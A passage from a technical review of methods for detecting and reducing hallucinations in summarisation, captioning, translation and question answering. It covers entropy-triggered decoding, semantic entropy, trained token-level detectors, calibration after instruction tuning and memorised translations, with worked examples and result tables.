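and "Swindon" wins. Unlike the entropy penalty, this correction differs between possible next words, so it can replace the wrong word directly and also works without a beam.

But the calculation would be the same if the arrest had been in London, and the rule would then introduce an error. The rule is based on the assumption that common words are more likely to be wrong at uncertain steps, which can be true on average but false for a particular article.

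With beam search, the formula taken literally favours candidates that pass through uncertain steps over those that avoid them, because ln q is never positive and so the correction can only raise a token's score. The published token scores went down under the new rule, so van der Poel and colleagues probably rescaled the adjusted scores into probabilities, which removes most of this advantage.

### Evidence for the switch

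Van der Poel and colleagues tested the idea on XSum with BART and a smaller Transformer. They first measured each model's entropy on 500 human-written reference summaries in which annotators had marked unsupported spans. Entropy in one model averaged 2.39 nats for supported tokens and 3.11 for the first token of an unsupported span. In the other, the averages were 3.81 and 4.20. The paper is inconsistent about which averages belong to which model. Later tokens in an unsupported span had about the same entropy as supported ones, so a trigger based on entropy has to detect the start of a hallucination.

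These averages also show that the trigger is imprecise. The chosen thresholds were about 3.6 nats for both models, but in one model the average for supported tokens is higher than that, so the rule must apply to many tokens that don't need correcting.

The table compares ordinary beam search with the switching rule. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the reference summary, and the other two measures estimate faithfulness automatically.

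| Measure | Transformer: beam search | Transformer: switching | BART: beam search | BART: switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.252 | 0.249 | 0.372 | 0.372 |
| FACTScore | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| FactCC | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.232 | 0.227 |

The two faithfulness measures disagree for both models. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because it relies on a detector trained for XSum, whereas FactCC was trained on a different news dataset. This is reasonable, but they had no human judgements to check which measure is more accurate. They also tuned λ and τ on the same 500 summaries they used to test whether the rule lowers the probability of unsupported tokens, which weakens that evidence.

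Restricting the correction to uncertain steps limited the loss of quality. ROUGE-L fell by 1% with the switching rule, compared with 3.1% when mutual information was used at every step. But individual summaries could still get worse. In one article, a drunk driver hit and killed a man on a motorbike. The Transformer's ordinary summary said that the driver had been jailed for causing a man's death, while the summary with switching said that he had crashed into a car and that a couple had been killed.

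Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, repeated the test with BART on 11,333 XSum articles. They also tried giving the language model three keywords from the article, so that the correction would apply to words that are typical of the topic. The word "warning", for example, is not especially common in general but is common in economic news, so a summariser may use it even for an optimistic forecast. AlignScore in the table is another automatic measure of faithfulness.

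| Decoding rule | AlignScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 60.02 | 35.90 |
| Mutual information at every step | 60.06 | 35.88 |
| Mutual information at uncertain steps | 60.09 | 35.90 |
| With keywords, at every step | 60.57 | 35.76 |
| With keywords, at uncertain steps | 60.78 | 35.81 |

The 2022 rule was almost indistinguishable from beam search. Adding the keywords brought a small but statistically significant improvement, about 0.2 points of which came from the entropy trigger. Some of the rest may be unrelated to mutual information, because Chae and colleagues also gave the keywords to the summariser.

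Many errors remained even with the keywords. Two of the researchers checked the summaries with low AlignScores in a sample of 500 and found errors in 232. In 57 of these, the keywords suited the article but the summary contained a wrong number, name or statistic. Correcting for topic is unlikely to help much with such errors, since two dates may be equally typical of the same topic.

A higher AlignScore doesn't always mean a better summary, either. A randomly chosen sentence from the article scored 97.64. A model fine-tuned for faithfulness scored 68.70, but it summarised an article about a fall in Bitcoin's price as "The crypto-currency, Bitcoin."

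Later work uses the same trigger for other purposes. *Entropy-Tree* (2026) splits generation into several branches at high-entropy tokens and reports better accuracy and calibration when a model generates several answers. These results do not measure faithfulness to a source. The method also needs both attention scores and token probabilities, and some commercial interfaces provide neither.

### Confident decoding for tables

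An entropy trigger misses unsupported words that are easy to predict. In *Sticking to the Facts*, Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019) designed a confidence score for this problem in data-to-text generation. In their main example, the table describes Frank Lino, and its only hint at his occupation is a caption identifying the picture as an FBI surveillance photo. An ordinary model called Lino, who was a member of a crime family, "an American criminal defense attorney".

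The score for a word yₜ combines two quantities:

$$C_t(y_t) = A_t + (1 - A_t)\,P_B(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The attention score Aₜ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the source contributes to the prediction. The model predicts each word from the sum of two vectors, aₜ from the source and hₜ from the text so far, and

$$A_t = \frac{\lVert a_t\rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert a_t\rVert + \lVert h_t\rVert + \lVert a_t + h_t\rVert\right)}$$

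P_B is the probability from a small base language model trained to learn sentence templates. To keep the model from memorising facts, Tian and colleagues partly replace earlier words in its input with a placeholder if those words came from the source.

A word gets a high confidence score if it draws on the source or belongs to the template. Suppose the attention score is 0.3. If the base model gives "is" a probability of 0.9, that word's confidence score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.93. If the base model gives "criminal" a probability of 0.05, the score is about 0.34, even if the main model is nearly certain of "criminal".

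During decoding, the model multiplies each word's probability by its confidence raised to a power, which was about 0.65 after training. In the example, this roughly halves the probability of "criminal" relative to "is". If the attention score were 0.9, every word's confidence would be at least 0.9, and the multiplication would change the probabilities very little. The rule therefore has an effect mainly where the source contributes little, much as the switching rule has an effect only where entropy is high.

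The method works mostly during training. It randomly drops words from each training sentence, with a higher chance of dropping low-confidence words, and trains the model on the rest. The model learns to omit the kind of detail that appears in the training sentences but that their tables don't support.

Human judges rated 500 biographical sentences generated from Wikipedia tables. Confident decoding raised the share of faithful sentences from 79.6% to 86.8% without reducing fluency. The sentences became shorter, averaging 17.0 words instead of 19.1, and covered slightly less of the table, with one describing Frank Lino only as "an American".

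The special confidence score accounts for only part of the improvement. Tian and colleagues also measured PARENT precision, an automatic estimate of how much of the text the table or reference supports. The full method raised it from 77.6 to 79.5, and a version that used the model's ordinary word probability instead of the confidence score raised it to 78.8. That is more than half of the gain, which suggests that dropping doubtful words from the training data matters at least as much as the choice of confidence measure. The published score also requires a recurrent decoder, so it would need redesigning for current models.

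### Folding uncertainty into the choice between outputs

Minimum Bayes risk decoding compares several outputs for every input, so it doesn't need a flagged output or an uncertain step to trigger it. Daheim and colleagues pool outputs from several models, which normally requires training each model separately.

They also tested IVON, a training method that avoids the repeated training by learning a mean and a variance for each weight in a single run. It takes about as much compute as ordinary training. Drawing four sets of weights from these distributions gives four slightly different models, much as dropout does. The table compares this with four separately trained models, using a fine-tuned Gemma-2B. ROUGE-1, like ROUGE-L, measures word overlap with the reference.

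| Models used | English–German: LaBSE | Turkish–English: LaBSE | Data-to-text: ROUGE-1 | XSum: FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, ordinary training | 83.5 | 76.0 | 67.9 | 27.5 |
| One, IVON mean weights | 83.5 | 77.1 | 68.7 | 23.6 |
| Four drawn from one IVON run | 84.0 | 77.8 | 69.4 | 26.1 |
| Four separate IVON runs | 84.2 | 77.6 | 69.6 | 27.4 |

These figures are for full pooling, and the number of comparisons was the same in all rows. For translation, the four models from one run did about as well as four separate runs. But for Turkish, a single IVON model already achieved more than half of the gain over ordinary training, so that part of the gain came from the training method rather than pooling.

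On XSum, comparing outputs within each model before pooling raised the score to 32.9, but this gain also depended on using separate runs. With a single run, the same method scored 27.5, no better than ordinary training. Using a single run also did not consistently improve translation models trained from scratch. Daheim and colleagues found larger gains when the models' outputs were more diverse, so four draws from one run may be too alike.

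The pooled models can also be unrelated to each other. For German–English translation, pooling ten outputs from each of three models gave a BLEU score of 29.1, compared with an average of 24.6 for the individual models. The gain over the best individual model may be smaller. Pooling also raised the number of comparisons per sentence from 100 to 900.

Choosing by agreement compares the outputs with each other but, unlike the rankers in DeHallucinator, ignores the source, so it will select an error that most of the models make. For example, a stock sentence about friendly hotel staff could score very highly even if the source doesn't mention them.

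### Choosing a method

The table compares the four approaches on what they require and on how they affect outputs that were already correct.

| Method | Extra computation | Additional model | Effect on correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with dropout | Ten more translations per flagged sentence | Optional: COMET-QE or LaBSE for ranking | Almost all flagged ones stay correct |
| Mutual information at uncertain steps | A language model's prediction at those steps | Language model with the same vocabulary | Average quality nearly unchanged, some new errors |
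| Confident decoding | Retraining, but little during generation | Small base language model | Shorter, with slightly less detail |
| Minimum Bayes risk with several models | Several outputs per model for every input, plus comparisons | Several generators and usually a similarity model | Average translation quality improves |

For translation, rewriting is the best supported of these methods because it is the only one for which people checked both that hallucinations fell and that correct outputs stayed correct. It suits rare errors that affect most of a sentence, and it doesn't require retraining the translation model, provided the operator can read token probabilities and switch on dropout. It also leaves unflagged outputs unchanged, which the constant penalty can't guarantee.

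Changing the decoding rule at uncertain steps makes more sense when users see the text as the model writes it, or when one wrong word in a long output doesn't justify starting again. But the mutual-information version has so little measured benefit that it needs a human evaluation on the intended task before anyone relies on it. For a team that trains its own table-to-text model, filtering doubtful words out of the training sentences is more promising than correcting them during decoding. Minimum Bayes risk decoding requires the most computation per input, and is the natural choice when a team has access only to the models' finished text.

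## Getting an uncertainty score from large pretrained models

Most teams that use a large language model have a single model that another organisation trained. They can't train four more from different random seeds for an ensemble, and even holding five in memory is hard. Five models of 8 billion parameters need about 80 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times requires less computation, but the resulting models share their pretraining and may share mistakes that come from it.

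Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that the usual split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is hard to approximate for large language models, because they have so many weights, which users often can't access. The table shows the common substitutes, all of which work with one fixed set of weights.

| Score | Extra computation | Access needed | What it can claim to measure |
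|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities from one pass | Almost none | Token probabilities | Spread of the next-token predictions, whatever the cause |
| Variance of log-probability over samples | Several more outputs | Token probabilities | How much confidence changes from sample to sample |
| Agreement in meaning between samples | Several more outputs, plus comparisons | Text alone, in some versions | Spread over meanings, whatever the cause |
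| Detector trained on hidden states or attention | Labelling and training, then very little | The model's internal states | The chance of the kind of error that people labelled |

None of these methods isolates epistemic uncertainty. Drawing ten outputs from one model gives a better estimate of that model's distribution, but doesn't show how a model with different weights would have answered.

The choice of method often depends on whether it requires sampling, training data or access to the model's internals. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies methods by all three. Many commercial services return only text, so the only options are to compare samples or ask the model how confident it is.

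### Semantic entropy

Token probabilities mix doubt about content with doubt about wording. Semantic entropy tries to remove the second by treating outputs with the same meaning as one. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and others developed it further in 2024. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample several outputs for the same input.
2. Compare them with an entailment model. Two outputs belong to the same group if each implies the other.
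3. Add up the probabilities of the outputs in each group, and divide by the total for all the samples.
4. Take the entropy over the groups.

If S is the set of distinct sampled outputs and C is one group, then

$$P(C) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{s \in S} p(s \mid x)}, \qquad \text{SE} = -\sum_C P(C)\ln P(C)$$

Suppose a model has to state from the Currie Cup table who won the 1939 final, and five samples come out as follows.

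| Sampled answer | Probability | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Transvaal won 17–6 | 0.10 | Transvaal |
| The winners were Transvaal, 17–6 | 0.06 | Transvaal |
| Transvaal won by 17 points to 6 | 0.04 | Transvaal |
| Western Province won 17–6 | 0.03 | Western Province |
| The winners were Western Province, 17–6 | 0.02 | Western Province |

The samples have a total probability of 0.25, so the Transvaal group gets 0.20/0.25, or 0.8, and the Western Province group gets 0.2. The semantic entropy is 0.50 nats. Treating all five wordings as different answers would have given 1.46 nats, most of it from differences in phrasing. If the service returns no probabilities, one can use the share of samples in each group instead, which gives 3/5 and 2/5 and an entropy of 0.67 nats.

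Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision about each pair of samples. The degree-matrix score uses graded similarities instead. It equals one minus the average similarity over all pairs, including each sample paired with itself. If similarity is 1 within groups and 0 between them, the Currie Cup answers score 1 − 13/25, or 0.48. A related score, SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance), gives less weight to tokens that contribute little to the meaning and also compares the samples with one another.

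Most of the computation goes into generating the extra outputs. For a response of 194 tokens, the average length in RAGTruth, ten samples add 1,940 tokens. Grouping also becomes less useful as outputs get longer, because faithful summaries can differ in the facts they select.

### Results on translation and summarisation

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compares more than two dozen uncertainty scores using LM-Polygraph, a software library for such comparisons. The table gives each score's prediction rejection ratios, with the result for Stable LM 2 12B first in each cell and Mistral 7B second. COMET and AlignScore are two ways of judging an output against a human reference.

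| Score | XSum, AlignScore | German–English, COMET | German–English, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −9, 6 | 50, 45 | 11, 12 |
| Perplexity | 2, −15 | 38, 49 | 7, 14 |
| Mean token entropy | −41, −33 | 42, 51 | 10, 15 |
| Semantic entropy | 30, 28 | 45, 40 | 13, 15 |
| SAR | 20, 28 | 50, 48 | 15, 18 |
| Degree matrix | 30, 30 | 41, 34 | 31, 29 |

When translations were evaluated with COMET, the uncertainty scores that need a single pass did about as well as those that need sampling, so there was little reason to generate the extra outputs. When the same translations were evaluated with AlignScore, the degree matrix did clearly better than the other scores. This may partly be because AlignScore and the degree matrix both rely on models that assess whether texts support each other, and such models can make the same mistakes.

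On summaries, the sampling scores seem far better, and mean token entropy was much worse than random. But the summaries were very poor, with an average AlignScore of 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both were base models without instruction tuning, and the prompts contained no example summaries. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the scores would rank outputs from a system that usually writes good summaries.

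The order also reversed a year later in the *CoCoA* comparison, where perplexity did much better than semantic entropy on XSum. The two comparisons used different models and selected their outputs differently, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. At least for summarisation, a builder can't choose a score from a published ranking and has to test several on the intended system.

Vashurin and colleagues recommend sampling for long outputs because the ratio for total log-probability fell from 71 for outputs of one or two characters to 26 for outputs above 210 characters, while the ratio for the degree matrix barely changed (64 and 63). However, the task also varies with length in this comparison, since the shortest outputs include multiple-choice answers and the longest include worked solutions to maths problems.

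Both comparisons measure general quality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* is more relevant to hallucination because it tests 46 scores against hallucinations that people marked in RAGTruth, and also on three tasks without a source. It keeps only responses from two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, and feeds each finished response back through the model that wrote it to get that model's own token probabilities.

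Across all four tasks, the link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. The ranking of the scores changed from one task or model to another, although several of the worst stayed near the bottom. Some of the better scores ranked the responses in nearly the same order despite needing very different amounts of compute, so it makes sense to choose the one that needs less. The experiment also includes response length as a baseline, which is worth copying. A longer response has more chances to contain at least one hallucinated span, so an uncertainty score is useful only if it predicts hallucination better than a token count does.

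### Short answers without a source

Results from question answering can look much better. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested whether the first meaningful token of an answer already shows the model's doubt. The questions were closed-book, meaning that the model answered from memory. They took the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1, calculated the entropy H, and defined first-token confidence as

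$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

If four tokens are equally likely, φ is 0.70. If one has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, φ is 0.96. The value also depends on how many tokens the formula allows for. With 20 tokens instead of 100, the four equally likely tokens would score 0.54, so a threshold set on one service may not suit another that returns fewer probabilities.

Across two datasets and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, φ had an average AUROC of 0.82 for predicting whether an answer was correct. The share of ten samples that agreed in meaning with the model's main answer had an AUROC of 0.79, and the model's own numerical confidence rating had 0.70. The difference between φ and sample agreement was statistically significant in three of six comparisons, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that φ matches sample agreement while using about one eleventh of the compute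 for generation.

They also argue that φ captures most of the information in agreement, because adding agreement to φ raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average. But that gain is nearly as large as φ's lead, and for Mistral on one dataset it was 0.045, so agreement still adds some information that φ lacks.

There is little reason to expect the same from captions or summaries. The first word of a short factual answer often commits the model to a name, but a caption usually begins with "a", and the summarisation models of 2020 were most uncertain at the start of a sentence, regardless of what followed. Gabriel and Wang warn that their result may not transfer to long text or to answers based on retrieved documents.

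For longer text, a single pass can still separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about content, one claim at a time. Claim-conditioned probability replaces a token with the model's own alternatives and checks whether the claim keeps its meaning. Alternatives such as "started" and "opened" for "began" indicate uncertainty only about wording, but other years in place of "1956" indicate uncertainty about the fact. On biographies that Mistral 7B wrote from memory, Vashurin and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.74 for this score and 0.64 for the highest token entropy in the claim, using labels from GPT-4. There was no source text, so this result too is only a contrast with conditional generation. But the method suits long outputs better than sampling does, because a second sample may not contain the claim.

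### Variance over repeated samples

Kumar (2025), in *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals*, tried to locate hallucinated tokens by sampling. The method generates n outputs for the same prompt, with n = 3 in the main experiment, and calculates the variance of the log-probabilities at each position t:

$$\text{Var}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ln p_t^{(i)} - \mu_t\right)^2$$

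Here μₜ is the mean of the n log-probabilities. The method labels a position as hallucinated if the variance is above 0.5. Token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.14 give a variance of 0.72, so the method flags the position. Three probabilities of 0.05 give a variance of zero, so the method does not flag the position, even though the model's uncertainty was high every time.

Matching tokens between outputs by position also works poorly. If one sample begins "The race took place in 1956" and another "In 1956, the race took place", the formula compares "The" with "In" and "race" with "1956", so the score reflects differences in word order as well as any uncertainty about the facts.

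Kumar reports "hallucination rates" of 72% for GPT-Neo 125M, 65% for Falcon 1B and 27% for Mistral 7B on 100 questions that the supplied passage doesn't answer. These rates are the shares of tokens whose variance exceeded the threshold. Kumar didn't compare them with human labels, so they don't establish that the flagged tokens were wrong. One check also contradicts the formula, because it gives a rate of about 60% for Mistral with a single sample, where the variance is zero by definition and no token could exceed 0.5. The experiment shows that Mistral's token probabilities varied less between samples than the smaller models' did, but it isn't evidence that variance detects hallucinations.

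### Detectors trained on the model's states or on its text

A language model computes a long vector, its hidden state, and then converts it into token probabilities. Liang and colleagues note that each later stage is a function of the one before, so the hidden state carries at least as much information as the probabilities, which carry at least as much as the meanings of the outputs. In a demonstration with a small Qwen model, sampled answers to a maths question agreed on a wrong result, but the hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

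The simplest way to use this information is a probe. Given a hidden state h and labelled examples, one fits a weight for each component and calculates

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Applying a probe to a vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 4,096 multiplications per token, which is negligible next to the billions the model itself performs. The expense is in labeling the training data. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) similarly concludes that trained detectors are accurate but depend on high-quality annotation. A probe's output estimates how often people would label a similar case as an error, so it is uncertainty only in a loose sense.

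One can avoid labelling errors by measuring how unusual a hidden state is. The Mahalanobis distance compares it with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the hidden states for a set of training examples:

$$d^2 = (h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$$

This is arguably the nearest substitute for epistemic uncertainty, since it is high for inputs unlike the examples used to fit it. But it was little help in finding bad outputs in the LM-Polygraph tests. Its rejection ratios were 3 and 10 on XSum and 6 and 4 on German–English translation judged by COMET. The examples used for fitting came from the same datasets, so the tests may have included few unfamiliar inputs.

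Supervised detectors perform much better on some tests than on others. The captioning classifier that combined attention with probabilities clearly beat both basic scores, but ReDeEP did worse than chance on data-to-text responses.

Some newer detectors don't use the generator's internal states. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a separate model, TokenHD, that reads a question and a finished answer and scores every token. It therefore works with any text, including text from services that return no probabilities, but its scores don't measure the generator's uncertainty.

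GPT-4o-mini solved maths problems to produce the training data, and four other language models marked the faulty passages in its answers. The four models' marks were weighted by how well each model agreed with stronger models on a validation set. Because faulty tokens are rare, training gives them more weight than sound ones. If 5% of the tokens in an answer are faulty, each faulty token counts 19 times as much as a sound one.

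The table shows the F1 for hallucinated tokens achieved by the largest version, which has 8 billion parameters. The right-hand column shows the results when the training data also includes code from both generators and maths solutions from Gemini.

| Text to check | Trained on GPT-4o-mini's maths | With the added data |
|---|---|---|
| Maths by GPT-4o-mini | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Code by GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.74 |
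| Maths by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Code by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.68 |

Training on code solved much of the problem with code, but training on Gemini's maths examples hardly helped with Gemini's maths. So a detector that works for one generator needs to be retested when the generator changes, even if the task stays the same.

The largest TokenHD detector wrongly flagged about 1.3% of tokens in correct maths solutions and the smallest about 5%, or roughly 4 and 16 tokens in a 300-token solution. GPT-5 and o3, rather than people, produced the reference labels, although human raters scored the labels' quality at 4.63 out of 5. The evaluation is therefore a well-designed test of agreement with strong language models. TokenHD also did better than its untrained starting model on questions about financial data, but Min and colleagues did not test it on captions, translations or summaries.

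### What instruction tuning does to the probabilities

Pretraining rewards a model for assigning high probability to the words that come next in its training text, which pushes its probabilities towards real frequencies. Instruction tuning teaches the model to follow requests, often by rewarding responses that people prefer. Such rewards push the model to concentrate probability on preferred responses, but do not push it to keep that probability equal to the chance of being right.

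OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known measurement of how post-training affects calibration. On part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the model's calibration error rose from 0.7% before post-training to 7.4% after it. This measurement does not cover text generated from a source.

Tuning can worsen calibration without worsening detection. Suppose it raises every probability to the fourth power and rescales the results. If a model is choosing between two tokens, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.84 and 0.16, while 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.97 and 0.03. The less certain case still ranks as more suspect, so the AUROC is unchanged. But a rule that flags top probabilities below 0.8 would flag both cases before tuning and neither afterwards. Real tuning is unlikely to change all probabilities so regularly, so it can also worsen the ranking.

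The LM-Polygraph results are weak evidence that tuning lowers the degree matrix's rejection ratio. Averaged over three question-answering datasets, the ratio was 45 for the base version of Stable LM and 36 for the tuned version, and 48 and 34 for the same versions of Mistral. A plausible reason is that a model with more concentrated probabilities repeats itself more often, so its samples agree whether or not they are right. However, the prompts also differed between the base and tuned versions, so tuning may not explain the whole drop.

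Tuned models can state their confidence when asked, but this is not a dependable replacement for probabilities. With GPT-4o-mini, the best stated-confidence method had a ratio of 44 on MMLU, compared with 32 for the best score based on comparing samples. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a supplied passage, stated confidence did worse than comparing samples, reaching at most 28 compared with 36.

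Calibration is easier to repair than ranking. Vashurin and colleagues fit a curve that converts raw uncertainty into the average quality of held-out outputs with similar scores. They require the curve to fall as uncertainty rises, which keeps the outputs in the same order. Averaging quality within bins also improves calibration but can change the order. For a faithfulness check, the held-out outputs need human labels for hallucination and have to come from the tuned model that will be used. A curve or threshold from the base model, or from an earlier version of a commercial service, may not fit the current model.

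## Confident hallucinations and uncertain correct outputs

Calibration can correct the probability attached to a score, but it can't help if the model's uncertainty was lower for a false word than for a true one. Suppose a captioning model has written "a cat asleep on the", and the photograph shows a cat on a sofa. In one case, the model gives "bed" a probability of 0.98 and "floor" and "rug" 0.01 each. In another, it gives "sofa", "couch" and "settee" 1/3 each.

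| | "Bed" at 0.98 | Three synonyms at 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| Negative log-probability of the chosen word | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| Epistemic uncertainty if five models agree | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that the next word is wrong | 100% | 0% |

Entropy is ten times as high in the case where the model can't go wrong. Epistemic uncertainty avoids this false alarm but still misses the error, because five models trained on the same captions can all learn that cats usually sleep on beds. If just one of the five instead gives 0.98 to "sofa" and 0.01 each to "bed" and "floor", epistemic uncertainty rises from 0 to 0.48 nats.

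Adding up the probabilities of synonyms, as semantic entropy does for whole outputs, would also remove the false alarm. Entropy would fall to 0 in the second case and stay at 0.11 in the first.

A detector can have a good AUROC and still miss most confident hallucinations at any practical threshold. Suppose 70% of hallucinations score as more suspect than every sound output, and the other 30%, the confident ones, have the same score distribution as sound outputs. The AUROC is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85. But to catch 90% of the hallucinations, the detector has to catch two-thirds of the confident ones, which means also flagging two-thirds of the sound outputs.

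Xiao and Wang's captioning experiment gives a rough idea of how common confident errors were in a small model. In the reconstructed counts, 2 of the 67 verbs in the Transformer's lowest-entropy bin were unsuitable. These made up 5% or 6% of all the unsuitable verbs in the sample, but two verbs are too few to give a reliable rate.

### How an unsupported word becomes predictable

A strong language prior can outweigh what the model gets from the source. Bayes' rule shows how. Suppose a caption so far reads "a plate of broccoli and a", and the photograph shows a spoon:

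$$\frac{p(\text{fork}\mid x, y_{<i})}{p(\text{spoon}\mid x, y_{<i})} = \frac{p(\text{fork}\mid y_{<i})}{p(\text{spoon}\mid y_{<i})}\times\frac{p(x\mid \text{fork}, y_{<i})}{p(x\mid \text{spoon}, y_{<i})}$$

The first ratio on the right comes from the text alone, and the second compares how well the image fits each word. If "fork" is 99 times as likely as "spoon" from the text, and the image favours "spoon" by 10 to 1, the final odds are 9.9 to 1 for "fork". If these are the only two possible words, "fork" has a probability of 0.91, and the entropy is 0.31 nats. The model confidently writes "fork" even though it has recognised the spoon fairly well.

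Grammar can have a similar effect in translation. *Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026) discusses colloquial Sinhala, which often leaves out the subject. English needs a subject, so the translation system inserts one. A pronoun such as "he" may then be easy to predict from the English, although nothing in the Sinhala corresponds to it. Many of these insertions are legitimate, which makes them hard to label as well as to detect.

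An error can also make the words after it predictable. If a model describing the Currie Cup table starts to name the wrong winner, it might give "Western" a probability of 0.3. Once "Western" is in the text, "Province" might have a probability of 0.99. The second word belongs to the same false claim, but its measured uncertainty is close to zero.

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, looked for this pattern in RAGTruth responses from Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 chat models, with 1,395 to 1,953 hallucinated spans per model. They recomputed each model's predictions for its own responses, grouped the hallucinated tokens by their position in the span, and compared each group with non-hallucinated tokens. For the first token of a span, entropy had an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens, no score based on the model's predictions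 had an AUROC much above 0.5.

Spans had a median length of six to eight tokens, so most of the tokens in any average are later ones. If a seven-token span has an AUROC of 0.8 for its first token and 0.52 for the other six, the overall AUROC is 0.56. So a detector that is fairly good at finding where hallucinations begin can look almost useless when scored on every hallucinated token. This agrees with van der Poel and colleagues' results on XSum summaries, where entropy was higher only at the first token of an unsupported span.

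Part of the difference may arise because annotated spans often begin where a new name or fact begins, and such places are hard to predict even when the fact is right. Snel and Oh also examined tokens that were not hallucinated, but they counted positions from the start of the response, so their results don't show whether the first word of a supported fact is just as hard to predict. In the *HalOmi* translations, Dale and colleagues noticed that log-probability tended to single out the beginnings of words and sentences in general.

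The AUROC for the first token also varied widely between individual responses, so an entropy threshold may work well on one response and badly on another. When the threshold flags a token, a system should check the entire phrase that follows, because the rest of a false phrase will probably fall below the threshold.

### Memorised sentences

A model that has memorised a training sentence could, in principle, reproduce it with high confidence for the wrong source. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether memorisation leads to hallucination at all. They trained ten small German–English models, each on a random selection of about 101,000 sentence pairs out of 160,000. For each pair, they compared the models that had seen it with those that had not:

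$$\text{mem}(i) = \text{average chrF if pair } i \text{ was in training} - \text{average chrF if it was not}$$

The chrF score measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference. A high memorisation value means the models could translate the sentence well only if they had seen it. For example, the sentence "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", had a value of 0.94.

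They then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 others chosen at random, and inserted a common word at the start of each. They repeated this with 30 different words and counted a hallucination if a reasonable translation turned into one with almost no overlap with the original output. This happened to 51 of the memorised sentences and 1 of the random ones. The difference depends on the measure of memorisation. With BLEU instead of chrF, the numbers were 42 and 2, and with exact matches to the reference they were 8 and 4.

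In a second experiment, Raunak and colleagues produced recitation directly by adding 21,000 faulty pairs to the training data, in which 21 English sentences each appeared 1,000 times with unrelated German sentences. The model then translated 21 German sentences it had not seen. Nine translations were hallucinations, and eight of those were exact copies of training sentences. The model's BLEU score on an ordinary test set fell only from 33.65 to 33.26, so a routine quality check would hardly have revealed the problem. From English to German, only 2 of the 21 translations were hallucinations, both of them copies.

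Raunak and colleagues didn't report the probabilities of these outputs, but one can estimate them for perfect recitation. A model choosing between 21 equally likely sentences with different first words has a first-token entropy of ln 21, or 3.04 nats. It can then recite the rest with near certainty. For a 12-token sentence, the sequence log-probability would be −3.04/12, or −0.25, which is higher than the average of −0.44 that Fomicheva and colleagues measured for Estonian sentences from the training domain. Sequence log-probability would therefore not flag the recited sentence as a hallucination, but the entropy of its first token would.

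The German–English hallucination dataset shows the opposite pattern. Fully detached translations, which are the most likely to come from memory, were the easiest to detect by low confidence. However, memorisation and low confidence can coexist. Most of the distinct translations contained frequent phrases rather than a complete training sentence, and a model that can continue "The staff were" in many familiar ways must divide its probability among them. The model may also produce a stock sentence because it gives every translation a low probability, in which case the stock sentence is the most probable output but its probability is still low.

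Memorisation is therefore a plausible source of these hallucinations' wording, but that doesn't imply that the model was confident in them. The dataset can't show how often confident recitation occurs, because it contains only translations that some detector had flagged as suspicious. The rule that Guerreiro and colleagues used to find repeated translations caught only 7 of the 118 fully detached translations, so it would be a weak safeguard against confident recitation.

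### Confident errors in Sinhala–English translation

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke argue that confidence is especially unreliable when a system translates into English from a language with little training data. The system may be poor at interpreting the source but very good at writing English. To find errors that confidence misses, they trained a separate detector, based on the multilingual model mDeBERTa, that uses the source and the translation to label each English word.

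They created the training examples by altering correct English translations in five ways. Four were swapping names, replacing words with their opposites, exchanging subject and object, and changing numbers. In the fifth, the translation model NLLB 1.3B rewrote the English sentence by sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. On a balanced test set of 3,017 synthetic examples, the detector had an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.880 for log-probability and 0.882 for LaBSE similarity. When they tuned a weighted combination of the three scores, log-probability got a weight of zero.

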